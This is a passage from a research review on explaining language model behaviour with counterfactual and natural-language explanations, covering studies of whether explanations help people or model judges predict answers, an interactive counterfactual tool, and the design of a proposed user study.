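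Hong and Roth's results are less encouraging. On questions with two possible answers, their model judge made the same prediction as the volunteers only about 60 per cent of the time. The model judges also seemed to benefit far more from explanations than people did. With GPT-4's explanations, the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, rose by about 30 points on average.

Most of that gain comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas the volunteers always had to choose. Explanations made GPT-3.5 much more willing to guess. On the questions it did answer, its accuracy rose by only about 2 points, roughly the same as for people. (Some entries in the paper's tables contradict each other, and the questions it newly answered may have been harder, so this is a rough figure.)

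Later in the year, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation, with GPT-5-mini as the only reader. The models being explained answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini had to predict their answers to other questions about the same passages.

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 points |
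| The most influential sentence | 10 to 17 points |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| The influential text, rewritten fluently | about 2 points |
| The most influential word | −1 to +1 point |

If people respond in the same way, explanations that show only a single swapped word, as the WordNet method's often do, may not help them much. But much of what the reader learned from Llama's reasoning was about the passage rather than the model. The reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points, and it also improved predictions of two other models' answers by 18 points on average.

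*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports more positive results. It found that leading models' answers could be predicted better with their explanations than without them in seven domains, and that models had some privileged knowledge of themselves.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to estimate whether the edit would change a model's behaviour. They also tested three tools that read the model's internal activations, but none of them improved the agent's estimates. One tool describes activations in ordinary language, but its descriptions included a causal claim for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect. Training models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour worked better, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompt. Mayne and colleagues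 had left open whether such training would work.

None of these experiments shows that a person would benefit. A null result may not carry over to people either, because an explanation can give a nurse information that a strong model already has. In Hong and Roth's first study, the weaker judge gained about twice as much as the stronger one. Domnich and colleagues warn that tuning explanations to score well on rating models like theirs may raise the scores without helping people.

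### Letting people try the changes themselves

LLM Analyzer lets people explore many changes interactively instead of giving them one finished explanation. Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis*, which they presented at the visualisation conference IEEE VIS in November 2025. The tool uses grammar rather than a knowledge graph to decide which changes make sense, and they tested it on GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning.

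A tool splits the prompt into pieces that can be removed while keeping the sentence grammatical. For example, in "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck", "in" and "the neck" must be kept or removed together. The user can merge pieces or supply replacements, and a language model also suggests some. The tool then runs the model being explained five times on each version of the prompt and records how often the answer meets a condition the user sets. A table shows which pieces raise or lower that rate, and the user can group the versions by the pieces they contain. On 5,000 sentences from five fields, 97.2 per cent of the shortened versions had no new grammatical errors.

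In the researchers' demonstration, GPT-3.5 correctly recommended the antibiotic nitrofurantoin for a woman with a urinary infection who was 22 weeks pregnant. The drug is unsuitable near the end of pregnancy. Changing "22 weeks" to "38 weeks" usually, but not always, stopped the model from recommending it. A doctor would want to know about this inconsistency before relying on the model.

Eight people spent 20 minutes using the tool to explain one of GPT-3.5's answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it an average of 4.12 for helping them understand the model's behaviour, 4.62 for exploring what-if questions, and 3.75 for finding out why the model gave its answer. They rated their own confidence in using the tool at 3.50 on average. Six researchers who tried it in separate interviews also liked it.

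This is evidence that participants liked the tool and felt a sense of understanding. Nobody scored their conclusions, had them predict new answers, or compared the tool with another. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and that the study did not involve a real application.

### Plausible changes and revealing changes

A counterfactual explanation can be true and still mislead someone who finds it satisfying. Replacing "chest" with "knee" seems a good reason to lower the urgency, so the nurse accepts the explanation and supplies medical reasoning that is not the model's. She would have learned more from an odder change, such as the one about the itchy scar, even though it would have satisfied her less. Kalyvas and colleagues found a related pattern in their largest Qwen models, which flipped their own labels less often when a request for a rationale steered the edits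 towards words that people had marked.

The survey by Domnich and colleagues shows how a preference for pleasing explanations could hide a serious fault in a model. Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan but would approve a man with the same finances. "If you had been a man" describes the smallest change that would get her the loan, and it is also the most important thing to know about the model. But the survey defines a fair explanation as one that "does not operate on sensitive features", so this one would score badly for fairness, even though the unfairness is in the model. It would also score badly for feasibility. A program that selected explanations by their predicted ratings would probably select "If you had earned more" instead.

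There is still a good case for that advice. A loan applicant can work toward a target income, but she can't act on an explanation that tells her to change her sex. Restricting the search to realistic inputs also avoids cases that will never arise, where, as Hase and colleagues warn, the model's response may reflect accidents of training. A plausible change can also reveal a lot, as "38 weeks" did.

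But some dependences only show up under changes that people are unlikely to put in a graph. Karvonen and colleagues found one when Gemma-3-27B explained a short program. The program contained a function with two inputs, confusingly named "max" and "min", which returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when the inputs are 10 and 2. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Renaming the inputs doesn't change what the function does, so a distance based on meaning would be zero, and a graph of programming concepts would give no reason to try the new names.

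A search for what a fine-tuned model depends on should therefore try every kind of change, including names, spellings and sensitive traits. The graph can then select the changes that a particular reader can use. A loan applicant would see the income she needs, and an auditor would also see that changing her sex was enough to change the decision. Using the graph to restrict the search from the start can hide some of what the model depends on. For example, Dervakos and colleagues suggest an infinite cost for making an old person young, but with that restriction the explanation can't reveal that the model depends on age.

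### The missing test on intended users

None of these studies showed a graph-based explanation of a fine-tuned language model to the people meant to use it. The bird study used a graph but did not involve a language model, and none of the language model studies used graph-based explanations. Crisan, Butters and Zoe (2024) piloted counterfactual explanations of a language model's sentiment analysis with ten people of varied expertise, but the task was general rather than specialised.

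The intended users of CFFTLLMExplainer would be people who build bioinformatics workflows. A test could show them a damaged graph and ask which tools the fine-tuned model will name. One group would see no explanation beforehand, a second would see the deletion that the search chose for another workflow, and a third would see a random deletion of the same size with the model's answer to it. The third group is needed because any example of the model's behaviour may help people predict it. If the second and third groups did equally well, the search would have added nothing for users.

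Such a test needs few participants if the benefit is large. Each group would need to make about 350 predictions for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent. That would take about 18 people making 20 predictions each, or somewhat more people because one person's predictions tend to resemble each other. Detecting a gain of 2 percentage points, like the one among Hong and Roth's volunteers, would take about 9,000 predictions per group.
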